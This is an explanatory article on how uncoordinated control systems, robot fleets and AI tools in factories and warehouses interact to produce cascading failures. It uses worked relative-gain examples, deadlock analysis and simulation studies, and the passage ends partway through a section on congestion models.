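# Cascading failures between uncoordinated AI systems in smart factories and automated warehouses

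## What are the AI systems in a factory or warehouse, and what connects them?

A modern factory or automated warehouse runs many automated decision-making systems at once. Some hold a temperature or pressure steady, some assign jobs to mobile robots, and others forecast demand and order stock. Recent additions include AI agents, which choose and carry out actions over several steps and are usually built on a language model. Operators often buy these systems from different suppliers, and each supplier tests its own product. A cascading failure begins when a fault in one system, or even an action that makes sense locally, disrupts another.

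Engineers know about these failures from proofs about simplified models, from simulations and from the records of working plants. These kinds of evidence are not equally strong. A proof holds only for a plant that matches its assumptions, and a simulation contains only the links its builder thought to include.

### From the sensor to the head office

Engineers commonly describe a plant with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment and software into levels by their distance from the physical process. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner bodies, gives examples of AI at each level. (Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment, as opposed to office computing.)

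Level 0 holds the sensors, valves and motors, which mostly supply data for training models that run at higher levels. Level 1 holds the local controllers. A controller is any device or program that reads measurements and acts on equipment to reach a target. The typical one is the programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer that repeats a fixed routine many times a second. The controller, the equipment it acts on and the measurement it reads back make up a control loop. Some newer controllers also run small pre-trained models that flag abnormal readings, balance loads or keep the equipment in a known safe state.

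Level 2 supervises a single line or cell through operators' screens and the software behind them, and models there monitor equipment for early signs of trouble. Level 3 covers the whole site. Its software directs production and stores years of measurements. Models use these measurements to predict when a machine will need maintenance or to recommend an action to an operator. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. According to CISA, language models are typically used at these levels, possibly on data exported from the plant, while levels 0 to 3 typically use predictive models and similar machine learning.

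Most of CISA's examples at the lower levels monitor or advise, but at least one plant has gone further. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, has given direct control of part of its Yokkaichi plant to an algorithm trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error against a score. The algorithm has to balance steady liquid levels, waste heat recovery and product quality, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The team trained it on a simulator built from plant data, and retrained it whenever its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. Operators then reviewed its recommendations before it ran on its own. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the controller is now a routine part of operations, though Yokogawa sells the product, so its account is partly advertising.

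### The warehouse stack

Warehouse software is also arranged in layers. At the top, enterprise resource planning software keeps the company's records of purchases, sales and money. Below it, the warehouse management system controls the storage and movement of goods. Such systems have done this for more than four decades, according to *Warehouse Software* by MHI, the trade association for material handling. The warehouse control system runs the conveyors, cranes and other machines, and MHI's *What is WCS?* places it between the automation and the business software. The newest type, the warehouse execution system, takes over parts of both the management and the control system, depending on the vendor. As a result, two products in one building can both contain logic for the same decision.

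Mobile robots come with a fleet manager, the software that assigns jobs and routes to a group of them. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a German industry recommendation better known as VDA 5050, describes the usual division of labour. The fleet manager hands out orders, calculates routes for robots that follow fixed lines, clears blockages, sends robots to charge and communicates with doors and lifts. Each robot works out where it is, drives its route, carries out its actions and reports its status. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) classes most warehouse systems as hybrids because they combine central planning with local decisions about how to carry out the plan.

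Machine learning is easiest to spot in the picking arms at the end of the chain. MS Direct, a Swiss logistics firm that moves more than 32 million items a year, uses a robot from the German company Sereact that can pick products without being trained on each one, according to PYMNTS's *AI Solves the SKU Problem That Stalled Warehouse Automation* (2026).

Large operators do not buy all these systems from one firm. The logistics company DHL runs thousands of robots from multiple vendors, each with its own software, and selects two or three suppliers for every category of robot. According to DHL's *So many robots, one simple integration layer*, a promotional piece from April 2026, connecting a new type of robot to the company's warehouse software often took six to eight weeks of custom coding at each site. DHL now links the robots to that software through a standard layer of ready-made connectors.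 Elsewhere the work falls to an integrator, a firm that combines machines and software from several suppliers into one working plant.

*Identifying the Key Vulnerabilities in the Warehouses of the Future* (Rodríguez García, Betts and Ponce, 2025) draws on testimony from more than 40 industry experts and visits to five warehouses. It found that integration becomes much harder when different vendors supply the management, execution and control software, and that a failure in one layer can cause further problems across the building. The experts, who spoke anonymously, described problems they had met or feared, but their testimony does not show how often these problems occur.

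### How much of this is AI?

Which systems count as AI depends on the definition. CISA uses one from US law that covers any system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. This includes even ladder logic, a decades-old style of programming in which an engineer writes fixed rules for a controller. CISA classifies it as AI without machine learning.

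Much of what vendors sell as AI in warehouses is optimisation, in which a program searches for the best plan according to a formula that somebody wrote. *SOAR* (2026), a research paper, describes one such problem for warehouses where robots carry shelves to human pickers. It represents the warehouse as a grid, each order as an arrival time and a quantity for each type of item, and each robot as a position and the shelf it is carrying, if any. The software must choose a workstation and a set of shelves for every order, and a next destination for every robot. Either a learned model or ordinary mathematical programming could make those choices, and the robots would receive the same kinds of instruction from both.

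Whether a system is labelled AI matters little for the failures at issue. An interaction failure is a failure of the whole system that occurs even though each part behaves as its designers intended, and very simple parts can cause one. If a room has a heater with a thermostat set to keep the air above 21 degrees and a cooler with one set to keep it below 19, both machines will run all day against each other, each as designed. They would use just as much electricity if either thermostat were replaced with a neural network trained to the same target.

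### Four kinds of coupling

The air in the room connects the two thermostats, even though they exchange no messages. Coupling is any link through which one system's action changes the inputs another system receives or the actions it can take. Factories and warehouses have four kinds of coupling.

One connection between the AI systems is the physical process they control. At the ENEOS plant, liquid levels, heat recovery and product quality all depend on the same equipment, so a single algorithm has to trade them off. If three separate controllers each handled one of these targets, each controller's corrections would disturb the other two.

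Shared floor space connects machines even more directly, because two robots cannot occupy the same spot. An adviser at an integration company told Rodríguez García and colleagues that robots in dense grid storage pass each other with millimetres to spare, and a slight movement might cause a collision.

Data and orders also link the systems, because one program's output is the next one's input. This means the wrong crate can go out even when no machine on the floor has broken. A large grocery retailer in the same study moved from an old stock system to a newer one meant to support AI and automation, and the change disrupted its handling of perishable food and its rule of shipping the oldest stock first.

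The last kind is shared computing, networks and power. A vice president at a consumer-goods company told the researchers that two warehouses had to stop in a single year, one after icy rain destroyed its grid connection and the other when it lost the internet. This dependence is growing. A former engineer at a robot maker said the industry is moving navigation and optimisation off the robots and into separate control systems, many of them in the cloud.

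A network diagram shows data links and shared servers, but not that two fleets use the same aisle or that two controllers draw on the same steam. An engineer needs the floor plan and process drawings to find those connections. Software suppliers are most likely to ask for the network diagram, which omits some of the most direct couplings in a plant.

CISA connects AI with this problem in one line of its table of risks, which lists "increased risk of cascading failure due to tighter coupling of actions" among the effects of unreliable AI. The judgement of nine agencies carries some weight, but the entry cites no case and is not a research finding.

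### Cascades and common causes

A cascade is a sequence in which the failure or abnormal action of one part causes the next part to fail or act abnormally. Suppose a sensor slips out of alignment and halts a conveyor. The station that feeds the conveyor has nowhere to put its boxes, so it stops too. Soon the robots that serve the station are queuing with their loads. Highly automated sites are prone to this because they have few ways to work around a stopped part. A retail executive told Rodríguez García and colleagues that in high-density storage, "when something fails, you have to stop completely".

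In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together because something they share has failed, not because one makes another fail. In November 2024, a ransomware attack on Blue Yonder, a supplier of supply-chain software, disrupted both Starbucks and Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, though neither company's problems caused the other's. Starbucks had difficulty managing staff schedules and recording working hours. Morrisons lost the system that managed its warehouses for fresh food and went back to manual work in most of them.

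The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A buffer or barrier between two machines can stop a cascade, but it doesn't protect machines that depend on the same server. Those need a second server. Real events often involve both kinds of failure. For example, a power cut stops robots that run on mains power, and it may also take down the network, so that battery-powered machines stop receiving instructions.

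Cascades and interaction failures also overlap. A cascade can start with a broken part, like the slipped sensor, or with an action that was correct by the standards of the system that took it. If every part in the chain behaved as its designers intended, the cascade is also an interaction failure, and a search for a broken component won't find one.

### How coordination goes missing

Coordination is any arrangement that makes systems take account of each other's actions, from a shared rule to a central planner. Systems can lack it to different degrees.

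At the extreme, robot fleets exchange no information. According to O'Shei's short blog commentary, *ISO 21423 opens the door for multi-vendor robot fleets* (2026), operators who wanted robots from several makers on one floor have usually had to divide the building into rigid zones or pay an integrator to connect the fleets' software. Rigid zones prevent conflicts by keeping the fleets apart. If fleets that exchange no information share the same space, each fleet's sensors detect the other's robots only as obstacles.

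Systems may also exchange information without a shared goal. On 14 October 2026 ISO (2026), the international standards body, published ISO 21423, which sets requirements for communication between mobile robots and fleet managers in a shared industrial space. O'Shei points out that a common message format does not determine who gives way to whom. VDA 5050 has the same gap because VDA excludes routing, priorities, congestion and the resolution of deadlocks (rings of robots in which each waits for another) from the recommendation. VDA also does not divide responsibility among operator, integrator and robot maker. It expects the fleet manager to resolve blockages but leaves the method to whoever builds the fleet manager. That may be enough where one fleet manager directs every robot, but the plans of two fleet managers can conflict even when every message arrives intact.

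Finally, a coordinator may have incomplete information. MHW Magazine's *BlueBotics brings forklifts and warehouse robots under one control system* reports a November 2026 software upgrade that puts manually driven forklifts and robots into one dispatch system. Without such a system, a forklift driver can occupy an aisle that the planner counts as free. The planner can also lack current information about a robot inside the system. Under VDA 5050, a robot that loses its connection keeps its order and continues to the last point that the fleet manager has released. Status messages are sent on a best-effort basis, so some may never arrive. Until contact returns, the planner works from an old position. The planner's model can also leave out relevant information. *SOAR* represents a robot by a position and a shelf, without battery charge or wear, so a planner that used only that description would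 have no warning that a robot was due for repair.

### An invented distribution centre

The distribution centre in this example and its numbers are invented. It ships household goods from a single hall, and orders must leave by six in the evening. Every few minutes, an order-release optimiser selects which waiting orders go to the floor, to maximise the number shipped before six. Fleet A, sixty robots from one supplier, carries shelves to the picking stations. Fleet B, forty robots from another supplier, takes the filled boxes to a packing conveyor. Each fleet has its own fleet manager. A maintenance-prediction model from a fourth firm uses motor temperatures from both fleets to estimate each robot's risk of breakdown, and withdraws a robot from service when that risk passes a threshold.

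All four kinds of coupling are present. Both fleets cross the same central aisle. The released orders become Fleet A's jobs, and after picking, Fleet A's deliveries become Fleet B's loads. If the packing conveyor fills up, Fleet B cannot unload. All the programs run in one server room, and all the robots depend on one wireless network. The systems are only partly coordinated. The fleet managers exchange positions but have no shared priority rule, and the optimiser's data always list sixty robots in Fleet A, even when some are out for service.

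On a busy afternoon, the maintenance model withdraws six Fleet A robots with warm motors, and picking slows down. The optimiser still calculates with sixty robots, so it treats the idle time at the stations as a shortage of work and releases more orders. Robots that would otherwise be parked now head for the central aisle, where both fleets begin to stop and start. Stop-start driving heats the motors, more readings pass the threshold, and the model withdraws more robots. This is both a cascade and an interaction failure, and a technician who checked the four products separately would find no fault in any of them. A power cut in the server room could also stop the whole hall, but that would be a common-cause failure, and the technician would find it in minutes.

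## How can two controllers that each work well alone fail together?

Process plants can fail in the same way as the invented distribution centre. In a process plant, the failure is simple enough to prove because four numbers describe the coupling between two control loops.

*Multivariable Feedback Control* (Skogestad and Postlethwaite, 2005) gives the example of a machine that mixes sugar and water into a soft drink. One controller holds the total flow steady by adjusting the water, and another holds the share of sugar at 20 per cent by adjusting the sugar. If the flow controller adds one unit of water, the share of sugar drops. The sugar controller then adds a quarter of a unit of sugar to restore it, so the total flow rises by one and a quarter units. Adjusting the water therefore changes the total flow slightly more than it would without the sugar controller, which a well-tuned flow controller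 can tolerate.

Suppose one controller adjusts the sugar to control the total flow, and the other adjusts the water to keep sugar at one fifth of the mix. Each extra unit of sugar makes the second controller add four units of water, so the total flow rises by five units. An engineer who tuned the flow controller with the other one switched off would have measured a rise of only one unit. With both running, the flow controller's corrections are five times too strong, and the flow may swing back and forth even though both controllers work as designed.

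### The relative gain

Engineers measure this effect with the relative gain, the ratio of a loop's effect with the other loops switched off to its effect with them working. A gain is the amount by which a measurement has changed, once the plant has settled, after somebody moves an input by one unit. With two inputs and two measurements there are four of them. K12, for example, is the effect of input 2 on measurement 1:

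change in measurement 1 = K11 × input 1 + K12 × input 2

change in measurement 2 = K21 × input 1 + K22 × input 2

Controller 1 adjusts input 1 to hold measurement 1 steady, and controller 2 adjusts input 2 to hold measurement 2 steady. If controller 2 is off, input 2 stays fixed, and moving input 1 by one unit changes measurement 1 by K11.

If loop 2 is on, controller 2 brings measurement 2 back to its target, so the change in the second equation must be zero. That requires moving input 2 by −K21/K22. The move also reaches measurement 1, where it adds −K12 × K21/K22. Dividing the effect with loop 2 off by the effect with it on gives:

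relative gain = K11 / (K11 − K12 × K21/K22) = K11 × K22 / (K11 × K22 − K12 × K21)

The derivation assumes that controller 2 removes its error completely. Controllers with integral action do this once the plant has settled, because they add up the error over time and keep adjusting their input until the error is zero.

A relative gain near 1 means that the other loop hardly changes the valve's effect, so an engineer can tune each loop separately. Between 0 and 1, the other loop strengthens the valve's effect, as in the soft-drink machine, where pairing sugar with total flow has a relative gain of 0.2. Well above 1, the other loop cancels most of the valve's effect, leaving only a tenth of it at a relative gain of 10. Skogestad and Postlethwaite treat values of 5 to 10 or more as a sign that a plant is hard to control by any method, because small errors in the model start to matter. In one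 distillation column with a relative gain of 35, a 3 per cent change in a single gain would make it impossible to control both measurements independently, although the physics of a column may rule out such a change. Below 0, the other loop reverses the direction of the valve's effect.

The relative gain only measures two-way coupling. The textbook describes a plant in which input 1 strongly disturbs measurement 2, but input 2 has no effect on measurement 1. Its relative gain is exactly 1, yet changing loop 1's target can push measurement 2 to about two and a half times its permitted error. Such one-way coupling can spoil the product, even though it cannot make two stable loops unstable.

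### A worked example: the Wood-Berry column

The Wood-Berry model describes a column that separates methanol from water. It is one of four standard test plants in *Comparative Studies on Decentralized Multiloop PID Controller Design Using Evolutionary Algorithms* (Saha, Das and colleagues, 2013). An operator can change the reflux, which is condensed liquid returned to the top of the column, and the steam that heats the base. One more unit of reflux raises the measured methanol content of the top product by 12.8 and of the bottom product by 6.6. One more unit of steam lowers them by 18.9 and 19.4.

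Suppose reflux controls the top and steam controls the bottom. With the steam loop off, one unit of reflux raises the top reading by 12.8 and the bottom reading by 6.6. With the steam loop on, the steam controller corrects the bottom reading by adding 6.6/19.4, or 0.34, units of steam. This also lowers the top reading by 6.4, leaving a rise of 6.4. The relative gain is 12.8 divided by 6.4, or about 2.0. Each valve therefore has about half as much effect when both loops are on, so control is sluggish but still possible.

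In the crossed pairing, steam controls the top and reflux controls the bottom. With the reflux loop off, a unit of steam lowers the top reading by 18.9. When the loop is on, the reflux controller adds 2.94 units of reflux to offset the drop of 19.4 that the steam causes at the bottom. That reflux raises the top reading by 37.6, for a net rise of 18.7. The relative gain is about −1.0, which means that turning on the reflux loop reverses the steam valve's effect on the top reading but leaves its strength almost unchanged.

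### Why a negative value always leaves something unstable

A controller always responds to a given error in the same direction. If an engineer tunes the steam controller of the crossed column while the reflux loop is off, the controller will cut the steam whenever the top reading is too low. Once an operator switches on the reflux loop, cutting the steam lowers the reading further. Integral action then keeps cutting the steam until the valve reaches its limit, and gentler tuning only delays this.

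The engineer could reverse the steam controller so that the two loops work together, but the steam controller would then act in the wrong direction whenever the reflux loop was off.

A short argument about signs shows that no choice avoids the problem. Let c1 and c2 be +1 or −1, according to the direction in which each controller acts. For a plant that is stable without control, integral action requires:

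- loop 1 stable alone: c1 × K11 must be positive
- loop 2 stable alone: c2 × K22 must be positive
- both loops stable together: c1 × c2 × (K11 × K22 − K12 × K21) must be positive

If all three conditions hold, multiplying the two single-loop conditions shows that c1 × c2 × K11 × K22 is positive. Dividing this product by the positive quantity in the condition for both loops gives the relative gain, which must also be positive. If the relative gain is negative, at least one condition fails, so either the plant is unstable with both loops on, or one of the loops is unstable alone. In the second case, the plant may run well while both loops work, but become unstable when somebody switches off the other loop.

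In the doctoral thesis *Interaction Measures for Systems Under Decentralized Control*, Grosdidier (1986) extended the result to any number of loops. If a loop has a negative relative gain, at least one of these is true: the whole system is unstable, that loop is unstable by itself, or the remaining loops become unstable when that loop drops out.

Control loops often drop out, for example when an operator switches one to manual, a sensor fails, or a valve is fully open and can't increase the flow any further. Bland, in a student project on negative pairings, points out that one controller in such a pair has to run in positive feedback, so it adds to its own errors if the other goes offline. An ordinary event like a valve reaching its limit can therefore start a cascade, in which a controller that has been stable for years drives its own measurement away from the target.

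A positive relative gain is a weaker sign of safety than a negative one is of trouble. If two loops are each stable alone, a positive value means that they will be stable together if tuned gently enough, but their current tuning may not be gentle enough. Larger plants lack even that guarantee. Skogestad and Postlethwaite describe a plant with four loops in which every pair has a relative gain of 1 and every loop is stable alone, but the whole is unstable. However, Hovd and Skogestad found in *Pairing Criteria for Decentralized Control of Unstable Plants* that a pairing with a negative relative gain is sometimes the better choice for plants that are unstable without control.

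### What a tuner gains from knowing about the coupling

In *Numbers Beat Words*, Shu, Chen and Li (2026) had language models and conventional methods tune two controllers on a simulated plant with strong coupling. The plant has two pumps, two upper tanks and two lower tanks. Each pump sends part of its water into one lower tank and the rest into an upper tank, which drains into the other lower tank. The controllers have to raise the water level in one lower tank while reducing it in the other.

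Pairing each pump with the lower tank it feeds directly gives a relative gain of −0.06. Shu and colleagues used the crossed pairs instead, because most of each pump's effect travels through the upper tank. Each method had to choose two settings per controller. The score added the error in the tank levels to a penalty for pump movement, so lower was better.

| Method | Information about the coupling | Average score |
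|---|---|---|
| Pumps left alone | none | 22.7 |
| Each loop tuned separately with a standard test | none | 28.6 |
| Language model that received only its scores | none | 29.7 |
| Local optimiser from ten balanced starting points | none | 28.0 |
| Language model with a description of the coupling | in words | 16.9 |
| The same, refined by the optimiser | in words | 12.0 |
| Controllers fitted to a recorded experiment, then refined | in the data | 11.1 |

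The three methods that tuned without information about the coupling did worse than leaving the pumps alone. None of the optimiser's ten runs came below 20, while all ten runs of the language model with the description did.

Shu and colleagues withdrew their claim that the model had worked out its lopsided design from the coupling after they tested a revised prompt. The original prompt had also advised the model to let one loop dominate, and its sample answer set one controller's main gain to 200 and the other's to 8. When they removed the advice and made the sample symmetric, the model stopped settling on one lopsided design, and its average score over five runs improved to 13.9. Replacing the description with the bare table of gains made the scores much worse, between 18.6 and 27.1.

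The description of the coupling therefore seems to have helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because only the informed model also had instructions to explore boldly and keep the pumps steady.

A method without prior knowledge can also find the coupling if it tests both controllers together often enough. A global optimiser, which searches the whole range of settings, reliably found good settings after about 360 trial runs, while the informed language model needed 18 to reach a usable result. The best scores came from fitting each controller to a record of how the levels respond to the pumps, using a decades-old statistical method, and then adjusting all four settings together with an optimiser. This approach needed no language model.

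Shu and colleagues also propose the relative gain as an early warning of which plants will be hard to tune. Across four simulated plants, tuning got harder as the value moved away from 1. However, they calculated the values of the two hardest plants for pairings that their controllers did not use. For the pairings in use, the values are about 1.06 and 1.04, closer to 1 than the 1.88 of an easy plant. The negative value therefore cannot explain the failures on the four tanks. Those must come from something the relative gain leaves out because it describes only the settled state, such as how the levels move before they settle or the limits of the pumps.

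### Pairing the loops of a cement plant

A real plant has more than two loops, which makes the best pairs harder to see. *A simulation- and model-based approach to PI control pairing and tuning* (Svensen, Hørsholt and colleagues, 2026) examines the part of a cement plant that turns ground rock into clinker, the hard lumps that mills grind into cement. The material passes through a preheating tower, a furnace called a calciner, a rotating kiln and a cooler. Hot air from the cooler flows back to the kiln and the calciner, so a change in the cooler affects combustion in both. The paper's simulator models this process with 755 differential equations.

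Svensen and colleagues first paired inputs and measurements by hand, mostly choosing an input close to the measurement. For example, they used kiln fuel to control the temperature in the hottest part of the kiln. That pair has a relative gain of 19.4, so with the other loops working, the fuel has only about 5 per cent of the effect it would have alone. The calciner fuel's pair has a relative gain of 13.4. Only the pair linking the speed of the cooler's moving grate to the depth of clinker on it had a relative gain close to 1.

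A program then chose the pair with the least interaction, removed it from the list and repeated the process. It assigned control of the kiln temperature to the exhaust fan above the preheating tower, a pair with a value of 8.5. Dividing the cooling air into three separately adjustable flows improved the pairings further, and all but one then had values between 0.9 and 1.6, although neither fuel flow was used to control anything.

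The hand-chosen pairs worked despite their high values. They remained stable in 50-hour simulations, and settled faster with controller settings calculated from the model than with settings tuned by trial and error. With the trial-and-error settings, one air supply reached its limit, and the other loops shifted abruptly when it came off that limit, which is a small cascade between working controllers. The study shows that the hand-chosen pairs interact strongly, but it did not simulate the program's pairs, so it does not show that those would run better.

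### When the controllers learn

All these controllers keep their settings after tuning. A learning controller changes its behaviour as it gathers data, and that data goes out of date if its neighbour is learning too.

In the Wood-Berry column, while the steam controller is untrained and does nothing useful, the reflux controller can learn that one unit of reflux raises the top reading by 12.8. As the steam controller improves, the true figure falls towards 6.4. With the crossed pairs, the effect of steam on the top moves from −18.9 through zero to +18.7 as the reflux controller learns, so a steam controller trained on early data would later act in the wrong direction. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. Proofs that a reinforcement-learning algorithm will find a good policy usually assume that the environment's rules stay fixed, which is not true when a second controller is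 also learning. The algorithm at the ENEOS chemical plant avoids this problem among its own targets because it handles all of them at once.

Blanken and Oomen (2018), in *Multivariable Iterative Learning Control Design Procedures*, studied a simpler form of learning called iterative learning control. A machine repeats the same task, and after each run the controller adjusts its commands according to the error it recorded. They applied this method to a model of a large industrial printer whose print heads sit on a carriage that travels along a moving beam. Motors at each end drive the beam, and the controllers have to manage both the beam's position and the carriage's rotation.

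A learner for a single axis converges if every run leaves it with less error than the one before. Blanken and Oomen designed a learner for each of two axes that met this condition on its own, but the two did not converge when they ran together in simulation. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each learner can remove its whole error in one run if the other axis stays still, but its correction disturbs the other axis by 1.2 times as much. Correcting an error of 1 on the first axis creates an error of 1.2 on the second. Correcting that error leaves 1.44 on the first axis, and the errors grow by 20 per cent with every run.

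Whether slower learning helps depends on the sign of the relative gain. If both disturbances in the example act in the same direction, the relative gain is −2.3, and learners that correct only half their error each time still diverge, though more slowly. If the disturbances act in opposite directions, the relative gain is 0.4, and the errors grow when the learners correct all of their error each time but shrink when they correct half.

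Blanken and Oomen compared three remedies on the printer model. The first made both learners ignore all error above a low frequency, which guaranteed convergence but left a final error of 0.45. The second used a separate cut-off for each axis, allowing for the coupling, and reduced the error to 0.30. The third, a joint design based on a full model of the printer, reached 0.14, but such a model can be expensive to build. Even the cheapest remedy required a measurement of how each motor affects both axes, which a supplier responsible for one axis would not normally have.

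### Bursting

A learning controller can also become unstable after working well for a long time. This type of controller, called adaptive, estimates the properties of the process it controls and adjusts its settings to match. In quiet operation, the measurements barely change and contain little information, so the estimates can drift without any visible effect. Eventually the settings fit the process so badly that it begins to oscillate. The oscillation provides new information, the estimates recover and the process settles until the next episode. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) traced this pattern, which engineers call bursting, to several widely used estimation methods and suggested ways to avoid it.

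In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) add that bursting appeared only when a controller ran a real plant, so the controller's designers could not predict it. Short acceptance tests are likely to miss it too, because they tend to include many deliberate changes that keep the estimates accurate.

Bursting can occur in a single controller, but in a coupled plant the oscillation would reach neighbouring loops as a disturbance. Any neighbour that was also adapting would then adjust its own estimates to fit a few minutes of unusual data. A neighbour that works well might even make a burst more likely, because it would remove the small variations that keep the first controller's estimates accurate. Both effects are inferred from the mechanism of bursting.

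### "We have managed this since the 1960s"

Process engineers can reply that coupled loops are an old problem with established solutions. E. H. Bristol introduced the relative gain in 1966, and Grosdidier described it in 1986 as widely accepted in industry. Engineers pair each valve with a measurement so that the relative gain is positive and close to 1, and they tune the fastest loops first. They also make each layer of control at least five times slower than the one below it, so that the fast loops settle before the slow ones react. If the coupling is too strong for this, they can cancel it with a decoupler or have one predictive controller operate all the valves.

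Much of this carries over to learned controllers. The argument about signs applies however the settings were chosen, so a neural network that removes lasting error by moving one valve will have the same trouble with a negative pairing as a conventional controller. Separating the speeds also helps because, according to Skogestad and Postlethwaite, the exact settings of a fast loop then matter little to the slow one. A company could therefore retrain the fast controller without disturbing the layer above, as long as the retrained controller was still fast.

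That condition weakens the reply for learned controllers, because nothing in them holds their speed constant. The textbook's example plant, with a relative gain of 0.17, oscillates when one loop is five times slower than the other and settles smoothly when it is 22 times slower. If the slow controller were a learning algorithm rewarded for quick response, the reward would push it to speed up, and the oscillation would return. Learning also adds failures that the older rules do not cover. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described an instability in slowly adapting controllers that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed settings.

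The established methods also require somebody to measure the whole plant. Grosdidier described the usual practice of the 1980s as tuning the loops by trial and error, then analysing the complete system for stability and performance. When the controllers come from different suppliers, nobody may be in a position to do that analysis, and it would have to be repeated each time a controller was retrained. The measurements can also be hard to get. Svensen and colleagues note that cement plants often refuse step tests unless somebody has justified the risks in detail, because disturbing a kiln is so costly. A supplier that tests its controller alone learns K11, but on the plant the controller will work with K11 divided by the relative gain, which depends on equipment the supplier may never have seen.

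## How can one stopped robot bring a whole fleet to a halt?

Mobile robots share floor space as process controllers share steam or water, and testing them alone likewise misses how they affect each other. A supplier can show that its robot steers and brakes well on an empty floor, but in a working warehouse the robot's progress depends on the machines in front of it. When one robot stops, it delays the robots that planned to follow it. It can also complete a ring of robots that are all waiting for each other, or cause a jam on a floor that is already crowded.

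### Deadlock, livelock and oscillation

In a deadlock, every robot in a ring waits for another in the ring, so none can move. Suppose two aisles cross, each with one lane per direction, and traffic keeps to the right. The crossing has four squares, each with room for one robot. An eastbound robot in the south-west square needs the south-east square, which holds a northbound robot. The northbound robot needs the north-east square, which holds a westbound robot. The westbound robot needs the north-west square, which holds a southbound robot. The southbound robot needs the south-west square, which the eastbound robot occupies. All four could escape by moving at the same instant, but each waits until the next square is empty.

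In 1971 Coffman and colleagues set out four conditions that a deadlock in a computer requires. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, applies them to warehouses. At the crossing they take this form:

- Mutual exclusion: only one robot fits in each square.
- Hold and wait: each robot keeps its square while it waits for the next.
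- No preemption: nothing can take a square away from the robot standing on it.
- Circular wait: the last robot in the chain waits for the first.

All four conditions must hold at once, so removing any one prevents the deadlock. For example, requiring each robot to reserve every square it needs before entering removes hold and wait. One-way traffic isn't enough, because every lane at this crossing is already one-way.

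In a livelock, robots keep moving but make no progress. For example, two robots meet in front of a shelf, both back away to let the other pass, then both return and do the same again. An oscillation is a repeating pattern in the robots' movements or in the decisions of the software that coordinates them. A coordinator might resolve one deadlock by reversing who waits for whom, which creates a second deadlock, and then resolve that one by restoring the original order. Müller counts oscillations that block progress as livelocks, but some livelocks are not oscillations, because robots can dodge each other endlessly without repeating a position.

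An alarm that responds only to stationary robots would detect a deadlock but miss a livelock, in which every robot is driving normally and no loads arrive.

### How a delay spreads from route to route

A stopped robot can also hold up others without any ring. Many route planners fix the order in which robots pass each shared point. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) describes a common way to record that order, the action dependency graph. The graph lists every planned move and links each one to the moves that must finish before it can start. Some links join consecutive moves of a single robot, while the others keep a robot from entering a point until the previous robot scheduled there has moved out.

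Here is how a delay travels along those links, with invented numbers:

1. Robot 1 stops for 30 seconds because a box has fallen in front of it, and leaves a crossing 30 seconds late.
2. Robot 2 was due to enter the crossing immediately afterwards. It has no slack in its plan, so it also runs 30 seconds late.
3. Robot 3 must wait for Robot 2 to leave a narrow aisle. Its plan had 10 seconds to spare, so it loses only 20.
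4. Robot 4 follows Robot 3 into a picking station. It had 25 seconds to spare and arrives on time.

Each robot absorbs as much of a delay as the slack in its schedule allows and passes on the rest. A robot that depends on several others takes on the longest delay they pass to it. When traffic is light, most delays disappear after a few robots. In heavier traffic, more robots depend on each other and each has less slack, so delays spread further.

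Small delays are also hard to avoid when a route depends on many earlier moves. *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Delay Probabilities* (2016) represents them by giving every move a fixed chance of failing, which leaves the robot where it is for one step. If that chance is 2 per cent and a route depends on 40 earlier moves, the chance that all 40 succeed at the first attempt is about 45 per cent.

*A Holistic Architecture* notes that the fixed order guarantees the robots will complete the plan safely despite delays of any finite length, provided that the original plan contains no conflicts. The plan must also exclude rings of robots that all move up one place at once, like the simultaneous escape from the crossing. The guarantee does not cover a robot that breaks down for good. The robots that must pass after it wait, then the robots that must pass after those, and much of a fleet can stop without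 a single deadlock. *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule* (2020) proposes revising the order while the robots are running, so that a late robot does not always have to go first.

### A simulated warehouse that either works or jams

Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues studied what happens as traffic increases in a simulated warehouse for online fashion retailers (*Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, 2023). Motorised carriers, each holding a bag, hang from a grid of rails. The company EMHS was still developing the carriers for fleets of around 100,000, and the simulation software handled more than 3,000. The simulation divided the rails into cells that held one carrier each, and new carriers joined at random times. When two carriers needed the same piece of rail, the one with lower priority waited.

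Kuckling and colleagues ran the simulation 96 times at each of a range of arrival rates. At low rates, throughput rose in step with arrivals. At about 10,000 arrivals an hour, a few runs jammed, and the share of jammed runs grew with the arrival rate until every run jammed. In between, some runs delivered full throughput while throughput in the others fell close to zero. A sudden fall of this kind, which happens when too many units compete for the same space or service, is called congestion collapse.

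Averaging the runs hides the split. If half the runs deliver everything and half deliver almost nothing, the average is about half of full output, which no run produced. An operator who picks the fleet size with the best average may also end up close to the size at which collapses begin. In a second simulation by Kuckling and colleagues, robots pushed scattered objects together. Groups of six did this best, and with ten or more robots the results split into successes and failures. In a third, a swarm moving towards a light was fastest with about 15 robots, the same size at which failed runs first appeared.

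The simulated warehouse was much simpler than a real one. All traffic ran one way, and the software modelled no physics except a penalty for turning. It also left out the storage tracks, which might give carriers room to wait or more places to jam. The arrival rate measures crowding only roughly, because carriers that cannot leave accumulate. Kuckling and colleagues left open whether the split matters in industrial use.

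### Why a jam can outlast its cause

Kuckling and colleagues offer two mathematical models of the collapse. One is a queue with a single server, which could stand for one busy crossing. In a textbook queue, the average service time is the same however many customers are waiting. In this one, service slows as the queue grows, as it would if waiting carriers got in each other's way. The published formula appears to be upside down, since it makes service faster as the queue grows. Read the other way up, it gives:

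average service time = 1 + 0.3 × ln(0.2 × queue length)

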